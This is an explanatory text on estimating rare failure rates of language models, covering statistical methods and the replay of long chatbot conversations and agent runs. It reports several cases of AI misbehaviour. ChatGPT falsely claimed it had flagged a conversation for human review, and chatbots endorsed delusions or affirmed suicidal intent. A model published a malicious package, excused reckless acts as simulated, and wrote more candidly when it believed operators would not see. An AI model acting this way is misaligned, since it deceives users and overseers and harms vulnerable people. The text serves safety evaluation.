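All of these rates are averages, and an average can hide a prompt on which the model fails almost every time. Chaudhary and colleagues include jailbreaks in some of their prompts, but they say their certificates still describe average behaviour because nobody has shown that those prompts are the worst possible.

The worst-case rate is the highest failure rate on any prompt in the neighborhood. It corresponds to putting all the weight in the weighted formula on that one prompt, which is reasonable if an attacker is looking for it. It would greatly overestimate how many ordinary patients received bad advice, so the average is the right rate for that purpose.

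A worst-case figure found by searching is also hard to interpret, because it tends to rise with the number of prompts tried. The worst of 250 rewrites will usually have a higher failure rate than the worst of 25. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) avoids the need for a search by defining a certificate that caps the probability of each unwanted output for any prompt. But the cap applies to each output separately, and there may be a vast number of unwanted outputs, so the total probability of getting one of them could be much higher than the cap.

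A more practical option is to report what share of prompts exceeds some failure rate. Call F(t) the share of prompts on which the model fails at rate t or less. As Angell and colleagues show, the chance that n independently drawn prompts include at least one with a higher rate is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 has a failure rate above 10%, a sample of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues predicted such chances well for prompts they had held back. However, they seem to have divided the rewritten prompts at random, so most of the held-back prompts would have been new versions of requests already among the prompts used to make the predictions. Predicting the rate for entirely new requests is harder.

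The pharmacy investigators could report an average failure rate of 6% over 20 equally weighted wordings, a rate of at least 20% on four of them, and 40% on the worst. They should also publish the wordings, so that anyone who thinks patients ask differently can apply other weights. If they found the worst wording by searching, they should calculate its reported rate only from runs made after the search.

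## How can failures too rare to count be measured?

An investigator learns little from counting when no failures turn up. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this result rules out only rates above about 1 in 930. Measuring a rate of 1 in a million to within half its value would take about 15 million runs. An investigator who can see the model's token probabilities, or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), can sometimes measure such a rate with far fewer runs.

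### The exact probability of one output

An investigator can calculate the probability that an agent writes a particular phrase without sampling, by feeding the phrase through the model once and reading off the probability of each token. Suppose the phrase is "delete all files", and the model gives "delete" a probability of 2%, "all" 50% after "delete", and "files" 90% after "delete all". The probability of the whole phrase is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.9%.

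But 0.9% is the probability of only those three words, and "remove every file" or "wipe the folder" would do the same damage. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible outputs of three tokens and 10²⁵⁰ of fifty, so nobody can calculate the total probability of failure exactly, as Nazeri and colleagues explain.

The exact probability is most useful when the failure is one particular text, such as a passage copied from a book. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave models the start of a passage from their training data and calculated the probability p that the model would continue it word for word. The number of attempts needed for a chance c of at least one exact copy is

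n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For one passage, p was 16.2%, so a user would need about 6 attempts on average to get it, and 17 for a 95% chance of success. The usual test, a single run at temperature zero, missed this passage because at one point the correct token was the second most likely. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched the formula.

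Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A probability that high is strong evidence of memorization, because even a passage whose every token has a 90% probability has only a 0.5% probability overall. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

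At the 0.1% threshold, a user would need 1,000 attempts on average to get an exact copy. But Cooper and colleagues report that in later work they often got a nearly exact copy of such passages on the first try, by choosing tokens deterministically. The probability of one exact wording can greatly understate how easily a model produces something almost identical. For most harmful outputs the exact wording hardly matters, so investigators need a way to estimate the total probability of all the harmful wordings.

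### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by sampling from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. If q(x) is the probability of output x in the failure-prone model and p(x) is its probability in the real one, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. With k samples, and h(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

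(1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

In a simplified case, only two outputs are harmful:

| Output | Probability in the real model | Probability in the failure-prone model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

A batch of 500 samples from the failure-prone model should contain about 100 As and 5 Bs. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the real model's exact failure rate. In 500 runs of the real model, the investigator would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

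Angell and colleagues made their failure-prone models by steering. They averaged a model's internal activations separately over unsafe and safe examples, then added the difference to the activations while the model wrote. Stronger steering produces more failures but makes the outputs less like the real model's, so they blended the steered model with the original or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They tested five models, with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. They estimated that the method was 10 to 20 times more efficient overall.

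The direct counts also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests at temperature zero, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Some of that increase may come from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one.

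The comparison can't validate estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because the researchers left out requests with no failures in the direct count. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a count of 10,000 runs will usually include no failures, and when it does include one, the measured rate will be at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are far lower. For one question, they were 1 in 7 million for Llama and 1 in 200 billion for Phi-4, and no direct count supports either number.

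Importance sampling is most likely to go wrong when the failure-prone model rarely produces some of the real model's failures. Suppose the failure-prone model produced output B only once in 10,000 samples, giving B a weight of 0.2. About 95% of batches of 500 samples would contain no B, and their estimates would usually be about 0.00008. In most of the other batches, a single B would raise the estimate to about 0.00048, almost five times too high. The average over many batches would still be right, but an investigator usually has only one.

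### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting methods choose intermediate levels between ordinary behaviour and the failure, estimate the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiply those chances. For example, six successive chances of 1 in 10 give a probability of 1 in a million. At each level, these methods discard the runs that fell short and copy those that got through. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this with prompts and responses of increasing severity, without access to the model's weights.

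*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written answers. Imagine 100 of them, each with a weight of 0.01, of which two seem to be heading towards a failure. The method resamples the answers to produce 50 copies from those two and 50 from the other 98. The first 50 copies share the two answers' combined weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. The model then continues every copy separately. If five of the first 50 end in failure and no other copies do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

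The estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, but bad grouping makes it noisier. On a toxic-story task with a very small model, TinyStories-33M, the best version grouped answers by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later. It needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. Using the toxicity score throughout was worse than plain sampling.

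Even with the best version, a single run was too noisy to be much use. The failure rate was about 1.2 in 100,000, and estimates from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000. The reference rate came from about 13 failures in a million direct samples, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues report that some versions came within 1% or 4% of the reference, but the reference is too uncertain to show which was more accurate.

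They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with failure rates from 0.25% to 3.8%, which are high enough to measure by plain sampling. The best estimates were within 14% to 26% of the direct counts. The method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which steers partial answers by their expected final outcome, gave an estimate of zero for the rarest of these failures.

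Another advantage of weighted ensembles is that investigators can reuse the samples if they need to change the definition of failure after seeing the outputs. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures more than six times as common. Importance sampling, tuned to the old definition, gave an estimate 58% too low. The weighted-ensemble estimates from existing samples were off by between 1% and 14%.

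Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a method from physics to measure how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on simple children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They cut a finished text at some point, had the model write a new ending, and kept or rejected the new version according to a rule that favours extreme scores. The rule's bias has a known form, so they could correct for it. With about 400 million tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could from the same number of tokens. Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so those are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

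This method uses only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it if the service let them restart the model partway through an answer. It also needs a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to failure. Readability can be scored this way, but a grader that answers only yes or no gives every text the same result until a failure appears, so it can't show which texts are closer to failing.

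### Extrapolating from an amplified model

A developer that has trained a model to avoid a failure usually still has the version from before that training. ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, takes the change that the training made to the token probabilities and runs it in reverse. The probability of a token in the amplified model is

log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] − a constant

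where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the model after training, 0 gives the model before it, and positive values push further away from the training until failures are common enough to count. If the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line with α, the investigator can measure the rate and slope at one amplified setting and follow the line back to the real model.

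The main example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write code that compares secret tokens safely. At α = 4.5, it wrote unsafe code in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. If the slope there were 1.5, the estimate for the trained model, 5.5 units away, would be 12% × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 1 in 32,000. With a slope of 1.8, it would be about 1 in 165,000. A 20% error in the slope therefore changes the estimate about fivefold, and the same error has a larger effect over a longer extrapolation.

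Pernice and Aranguri had earlier fitted a line through several amplified settings. ALE gets the slope from a single batch by calculating how quickly the probability of each observed failure changes with α and averaging the results. In tests on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37. A typical case took 1,024 graded outputs and a few thousand ungraded ones, whereas a direct count can take hundreds of thousands.

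They also used importance sampling on the same batches. Twelve of the 41 failure rates came from the harder tests, which involved writing whole functions. For five of those 12, the table shows both estimates as multiples of the directly counted rate. The last column shows how many of the directly counted failures the amplified model also produced.

| Counted rate | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Failures also seen under amplification |
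|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 12% |
| 19 in 100,000 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 97% |
| 390 in 100,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 90% |

Importance sampling worked well when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the real one, and very badly when it didn't. In the first row its estimate was 77 times too low, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.02 times the counted rate. An investigator who saw only that narrow interval would have had no reason to doubt the estimate. The last column would have revealed the problem, but filling it in requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. Extrapolation was usually closer when the mistakes differed, though it was once eight times too low and once five times too high. All the tests used short pieces of code from one fairly small model.

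### Bounds that cannot be too high

Investigators can also use exact output probabilities to prove that a failure rate is at least some value. If they find three harmful outputs with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in 10 million, the model's failure rate must be at least 3.5 in 10 million, whatever else it might produce. Unlike a confidence interval, this minimum doesn't involve chance. It depends only on the probabilities and the judgement that those outputs are harmful.

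Nazeri and colleagues built a search for such outputs. It treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, and explores the branches that look most dangerous based on the model's activations and each branch's probability. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the search can add that branch's whole probability to the lower bound without exploring it further. If the search misses harmful branches, the bound is lower but still valid.

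They tested Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B on four harmful requests with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same budget found no failures, leaving upper limits of between 4% and 28%. The search usually proved that the rate was above zero, but its highest lower bound was only 1.3 in a million, and none for Phi-4 exceeded 3 in 100 trillion. Since 1,000 tokens is enough for only a few answers, a longer search would probably give higher lower bounds. In three of the four experiments, an output counted as harmful if it contained a word from a list, so a warning that mentioned the word could count.

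The method can show that a failure is possible but not that it is rare. Proving a rate below 1 in a million this way would require finding harmless answers whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%, which is infeasible for all but very short answers.

### Rare inputs

All of these methods except the black-box one estimate the failure rate on a fixed prompt. But a model may fail nearly every time on a prompt that almost nobody sends. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also addresses. The model always chooses its top-scoring token, and the goal is to estimate how often it chooses a particular token when the input is random. To obtain reference values, Wu and Hilton ran models with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight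 sources.

Importance sampling over inputs often found no inputs that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's alternative works with the model's activations instead of text. It splits each activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so 1,000 real activations give a million artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they often aren't, and it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

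Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations. They fit a probability distribution to real activations, then move step by step towards the region where the model outputs the target token. Their estimates for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. Some were far too low because the fitted distribution didn't match the real activations in the tails. The reference values are also imprecise at the lowest end, because a probability of 1 in a billion produces only about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs.

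Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, to estimate before a release how often a model will fail on the worst of the many prompts users will send. Insurers and flood planners use the same theory. In an invented example, a test of 1,000 prompts finds 100 with a failure rate above 1 in a billion, 10 above 1 in 10 million and 1 above 1 in 100,000. Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the failure rate rises a hundredfold. If that continues, about one prompt in 100,000 will fail more than 10% of the time, although the worst prompt in the test almost never failed. The pattern must soon break down, because the next step would give a failure rate above 100%. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on the assumption about where the pattern breaks down.

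According to Dorman and colleagues, Jones and colleagues applied this forecasting approach to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The forecasts need a failure rate for every test prompt. Angell and colleagues point out that, because sampling would have taken too much computation, Jones and colleagues used the exact probability of one fixed harmful output as a stand-in. That can understate a prompt's total failure rate, and it can distort the forecast if the model phrases its harmful answers differently from one prompt to another. Importance sampling could provide better estimates of these rates. With either method, the forecast applies only if users send prompts like those in the test.

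### Checking an estimate of 1 in a million

An investigator should first find out whether anyone has compared the method with direct counts at rates that low. None of these studies did so for harmful answers from full-size models. Angell and colleagues' direct counts stop being useful at around 1 in 10,000, and Reichherzer and colleagues' at a few in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu made the comparison at much lower rates, but for single tokens from tiny models.

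Investigators can sometimes afford to count rare failures directly. At the price Broadwater paid for short answers, three million runs would cost about $250 and should produce about three failures if the rate is 1 in a million. Three failures are too few for a precise figure, but enough to detect an estimate that is 77 times too low. For long agent runs, investigators can instead test the estimation method on an earlier version of the model that fails often enough to count, though a method that works on that version may not work on the final one.

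In importance sampling, a harmless answer that is equally likely in both models has a weight of 1. If the grader wrongly flags one such answer in a batch of 1,000, the estimate rises to at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the rate in question. People should therefore read every flagged output with a large weight.

Large weights are a warning sign even when the grader is right, because a few outputs then determine the result. The effective sample size measures this by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) sets targets for it both in the whole batch and among the failures alone. In the two-output example, a batch with 100 As and a single B of weight 0.2 has an effective sample size of 1.4 failures, which is clearly too few. But a batch with 100 As and no B has an effective sample size of 100, even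 though it missed B. To detect such a miss, the investigator needs estimates from differently built failure-prone models, or from a method with other assumptions, such as extrapolation. If the estimates disagree by a factor of ten, the investigator shouldn't choose one just because it has the smallest interval.

The calculation must also use the sampling settings from the incident. Cooper and colleagues let the models choose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If every failing output requires a token outside the top 40 at some step, the true failure rate under that setting is zero, even if the unrestricted probabilities give a rate of 1 in a million.

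Finally, a published ranking of these methods depends on how its authors score errors. The squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true rate treats an estimate ten times too high the same as one ten times too low. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true rate q and an estimate p is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

This gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu found that their method did better than Wu and Hilton's under the first score but worse under the second, because the older method tends to overestimate, which the second score penalizes less than underestimating. Both scores are infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the known true rates, which an investigator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite and lets the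 user set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

For an investigator, the right penalty depends on the claim. A method that tends to overestimate failure rates is reasonable for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but its estimates would be unfair evidence that a developer ignored a serious risk.

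## Can a long conversation or agent run be replayed?

Every method described so far needs an input that an investigator can send to the model again. A failure that builds up over hundreds of turns has no such input, because each reply changes what comes next. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's theory in its tenth reply, and the user responds with a bolder theory. If the tenth reply in a re-run is sceptical, the real user would have written something else, and the investigator can't know what. Agent runs have the same problem, with tool results in place of the user's messages.

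Given the user's first message, the probability of the recorded conversation is a product of two kinds of terms:

P = M₁ × U₂ × M₂ × U₃ × M₃ × …

Each M is the probability of the model's recorded reply, given everything before it, and each U is the probability of the user's next message. An investigator who has the model can sample replies as often as the budget allows. But the user's messages came from one person, once. Three methods deal with this in different ways:

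| Method | What stays fixed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix replay | The whole transcript up to a chosen point | How likely the failure was from that point |
| Replay with the original user messages | Everything the user wrote, but none of the model's replies | Whether the model's own replies would lead to the failure if the user wrote the same things regardless |
| Full re-enactment | The starting conditions, and the rules for a simulated user or environment | How often such a conversation or run ends in failure, if the simulation is realistic |

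### The Allan Brooks conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks talking to ChatGPT. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took 300 hours and contained more than a million words. ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He stopped believing this partly because he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

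The New York Times reported the story in August 2025, and its journalists tested other chatbots on excerpts from the conversation. If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, reports that Gemini quickly judged ChatGPT's claims to be baseless when Brooks consulted it without the earlier conversation. It also reports that Gemini behaved the same way as ChatGPT when the journalists tested whether it could.

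That account doesn't give the number of runs. A single bad answer shows that another company's model could fail from that point in the conversation, but not how likely the failure was. It also can't show that Gemini would have led Brooks to that point, because ChatGPT had written the replies in the excerpts. The difference between Gemini's two reactions suggests that the earlier conversation mattered, though a few runs could also differ by chance.

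Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the complete logs and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had released for detecting sycophancy and similar behaviour, and Futurism reports that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) gives the sample size as 200 messages.

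If Adler drew the messages at random, the 95% interval is about 79% to 89%, but it covers only the share of messages in this one conversation. It would be the same whether one in ten such conversations went this way or one in a million. The classifiers measured how bad the recorded conversation was, and the journalists' test showed that another model could continue it badly, but neither result is a failure rate for the model Brooks used.

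An investigator with access to the original model could estimate the failure rate by prefix replay. The false claim about human review is a clearly defined failure, so the investigator could restart the model several hundred times from the message before the claim and count how often it recurred. The log alone would not be enough, because GPT-4o, OpenAI's main ChatGPT model at the time, can process 128,000 tokens at once, less than a tenth of a million-word conversation. The investigator would also need to know which part of the conversation the model received at that turn.

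### Prefixes that already contain the failure

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used prefix replay on conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The researchers chose 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages in which the chatbot had behaved in a way that can promote delusions. For each user message in a stretch, the tested model received the original transcript up to that message and wrote one reply, which a language model graded. The researchers restored the original reply before the next message, so the tested model's replies never affected what followed.

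The original replies scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same prefixes, it scored 50.3%. They had expected a drop, because they had picked these stretches of conversation for their bad replies. The drop may also have been larger because GPT-4o had written only about 64% of the original replies, with others coming from different models, and because the replays lacked ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) and its memory of earlier conversations.

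This matters when a developer says it has fixed a problem. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the handling of users in distress. In the *DelusionEval* replays, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour. The fair comparison is with the 50.3% from re-running GPT-4o. Even an unchanged model would seem to have improved if compared with the 86.2% in the original transcripts.

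But the 50.3% is also a rate for conversations that had already gone wrong. In an invented example, a chatbot has a 0.5% chance per turn of endorsing a user's delusion for the first time, and then endorses it in half of its later replies because it tends to continue what it has been doing. About 63% of conversations will go wrong within 200 turns. Replaying late turns from one of those conversations will give a failure rate of 50%, while replaying the first turn will give 0.5%. Both rates are correct, but the 50% rate leaves out the 37% of conversations in which the problem never started.

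Investigators can reduce this bias by starting some replays before the first bad reply, or by replacing the earlier bad replies with neutral ones and comparing the rates. Anthropic partly took the first approach when it paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero, then jumped to about 40% after compaction, in which the software replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary. So a replay can give a very different result if it starts a few hundred actions later, or if it uses the full transcript where the model had only a summary.

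Shortening the prefix isn't a safe remedy, because length itself affects the model's behaviour. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the prefix, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After accounting for how often the original chatbot had already misbehaved, they estimated that each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similar relationship behaviour by about 6.

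Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) showed in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that a bad prefix doesn't affect every model in the same direction. One of the researchers played a vulnerable user called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, which came to support Lee's belief that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then gave five models a test message, either on its own or after the first 50 turns or all of this conversation, presented as the model's own. Human raters scored each reply for risky behaviour from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 without the conversation to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell slightly, and both it and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely as the conversation got longer. In some of the safer replies, the model took responsibility for the earlier mistakes, which GPT-5 Instant had made.

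If an investigator replays a ChatGPT transcript on a different model and finds no failures, the replayed text may have made the model more cautious. The model might still have gradually started to fail in a conversation containing its own earlier replies, which would perhaps have been less obviously wrong.

The study covered a wide range of situations but mostly took one reply for each of its 200 combinations of model, prefix and message. For a message that expressed suicidal intentions in metaphors, the researchers took five more replies from Grok 4.1 Fast. Four affirmed the intentions and one hedged. This result is alarming, but with only five runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 38% to 96%.

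### Keeping the user's messages unchanged

The second method avoids putting another model's misconduct into the prefix, because the tested model writes every reply. It fails when the user's recorded messages no longer fit those replies. If the model tells a user in a re-run that his formula is worthless, and his next recorded message is "Great, who should we warn first?", the conversation stops making sense. The model may then repeat its objection more firmly or go along with the user.

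Researchers can lessen the problem by writing messages that make sense after almost any reply. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicides and psychosis. GPT-5 turned them into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. The researchers prepared each user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how a condition gets worse, and ran every scenario on four language models, which produced 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini judged that about 37% of the replies it classified made further harm more likely, 53% made it less likely, and 10% had no real effect.

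The simulated users got worse on a fixed schedule whatever the model wrote, so the study can't show that a bad reply caused any deterioration or that a good one would have prevented it. The 37% is based on the grader's judgment of individual replies, made with the scenario but without the earlier conversation. The grader could therefore have passed a reply that was harmless on its own but repeated an earlier delusion.

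### Simulated users

A full re-enactment needs a user who responds to the model, and another language model usually plays that part. In *AI Induced Psychosis: A shallow investigation*, Hua (2025) had an AI agent play nine characters who become increasingly psychotic, three of whom believe they have made discoveries in maths or science. Because Hua instructed the agent to make the user's mental health decline over the conversation, the experiment can't show whether a model's replies would make a real person worse, but it can show when the model starts to push back.

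A simulated user who calmed down when given good advice would produce lower failure rates, and one who argued would probably produce higher ones. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the simulated user. Investigators with a transcript can at least check the simulation by stopping the transcript at many points, having the simulated user write the next message, and comparing it with what the real person wrote. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that a language model can authentically reproduce a user in crisis, which is why a researcher played Lee.

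Length is another limitation. McGill University describes a London study that tested each of eight chatbots on sixteen twelve-turn scenarios, half with explicit delusions and half with subtler ones. All 128 conversations were far shorter than Brooks's.

A replay's results can also depend on whether researchers reach the model through the chat interface or the API, the connection that developers and nearly all automated tests use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both routes. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation. The results differed greatly between the routes, so an API replay of an incident in the ChatGPT app may give the wrong rate even with the right model and transcript. If the 56 conversations were evenly divided, each model had only 14 per route, which is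 enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely.

### How small chances build up

Short tests can miss a failure that is likely in a long conversation. If every turn carries an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a 20-turn test has a 2% chance of containing one, and a 500-turn conversation has a 39% chance. When the chance changes from turn to turn, the probability of at least one failure in n turns is

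1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

where hₜ is the chance of failing at turn t among conversations that have not failed before. A prefix replay estimates this chance for only one recorded history. Other conversations will have reached turn t by other routes, so multiplying results from points along a single transcript doesn't give the probability for conversations in general.

The same arithmetic applies to stopping. Anthropic's research model backed off in 5.5% of ten-action replays. That result fits several very different predictions about longer runs:

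| How the 5.5% might arise | Stops within 100 actions | Stops within 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten-action stretch has an independent 5.5% chance | 43% | 94% |
| Half of runs have an 11% chance per stretch, and the others never stop | 34% | 50% |
| 5.5% of runs stop in the first stretch, and the others never stop | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The last two rows could occur if the model settles on a view of its situation in the first few actions and then sticks to it. Longer replays would help distinguish the three cases. In 30 replays of 100 actions each, we would expect about 13 stops in the first case and fewer than two in the third. Distinguishing the first case from the second would take a few hundred such replays. Even the first case isn't very reassuring, because the average run would continue for about 180 actions before stopping, and the model could do a lot of harm in that time.

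Correlation also means that the 37% of replies classified as harmful in the study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues can't be converted directly into a share of conversations. With about 16 classified replies per conversation, the share of conversations containing a harmful reply could range from about 37%, if the harmful replies were all in the same conversations, to nearly 100%, if they were independent. An investigator who wants to know how many users are at risk should count conversations as well as replies.

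### Models that recognise the test

Long replays give a model many chances to detect that something is artificial. In *DelusionEval*, software replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which could look odd in a casual chat. Anthropic notes that the messages a language model writes for its simulated humans can sound machine-written. Unedited text from real use is less of a problem, since GPT-5.2 seldom took it for a test in OpenAI's study. A prefix replay of a real transcript therefore starts with an advantage, but each simulated message or tool result that follows reduces it.

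Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's failure rate. A model may behave better if it expects someone to check its work. There is some evidence that Mythos 5's answers depended on who would read them. Its answers acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not see, and 13% of the time otherwise. These figures only cover what the model wrote about its actions, but they suggest that a model's answers to investigators may be less candid than its private ones.

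A model may also behave worse because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. The model was right about that in training, but Anthropic suspects that so much practice in artificial environments makes its models too ready to conclude that they are in one.

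Suppose a model recognises the test in 60% of re-runs. If it fails in 5% of those and in 30% of the others, the measured rate is 15%, half the rate in the runs where it doesn't recognise the test. If it fails in 50% of the runs where it recognises the test and in 10% of the others, the measured rate is 34%, more than three times the rate in the runs where it doesn't. An investigator who doesn't know whether recognising the test raises or lowers the failure rate can't treat a replayed rate as either an upper or a lower limit on the real rate.

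Reporting the two groups separately only partly solves the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The runs in which it suspects nothing may also differ in other ways. For example, the model may have considered the evidence in front of it less carefully, which could itself make a failure more likely.

A developer can check for all of these distortions at once by replaying a random sample of its ordinary logged conversations with the same model and settings. If it samples one new reply at a random point in each conversation, the new replies should fail as often as the recorded ones, apart from chance. Any gap too large to be chance must come from the replay itself, whether because the model noticed the test or because the replay left out something the original model had.

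## What must be preserved for a re-run to be valid, and who gets access?

A re-run measures the failure rate of the system that the investigator actually runs, which may differ from the one that failed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators. For repeated sampling, eight things matter most:

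| What to preserve | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The re-runs measure a different model |
| System prompt | An instruction that caused or discouraged the failure is missing |
| Sampling settings | The failure rate shifts, or some failures become impossible |
| Tools | The model can't take the harmful action, or gets different results |
| Retrieved documents | The web page or file that misled the model has since changed |
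| Memory | The model lacks facts from earlier conversations |
| Safety filters | The count includes outputs that a filter would have blocked, or a newer filter hides the failure |
| Conversation log | There is nothing to replay |

A developer can preserve the system prompt, retrieved documents, memory and tool results together by logging the exact tokens that the model received at each step. With the same weights and settings, that log is enough to resample the next step. A longer replay also needs working tools.

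### Updates and retired models

A developer can change a model's weights without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. That drop is weak evidence about GPT-4's programming ability, but an investigator who counted programs that didn't run as failures would have measured a failure rate of 48% in March and 90% in June.

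Some model versions last only a few days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. Suppose a short-lived version endorses a user's delusion in 30% of re-runs on some prompt, and its replacement does so in 1%. An investigator who unknowingly tests the replacement 100 times will probably see at most two failures, and might conclude that the original reply was a fluke.

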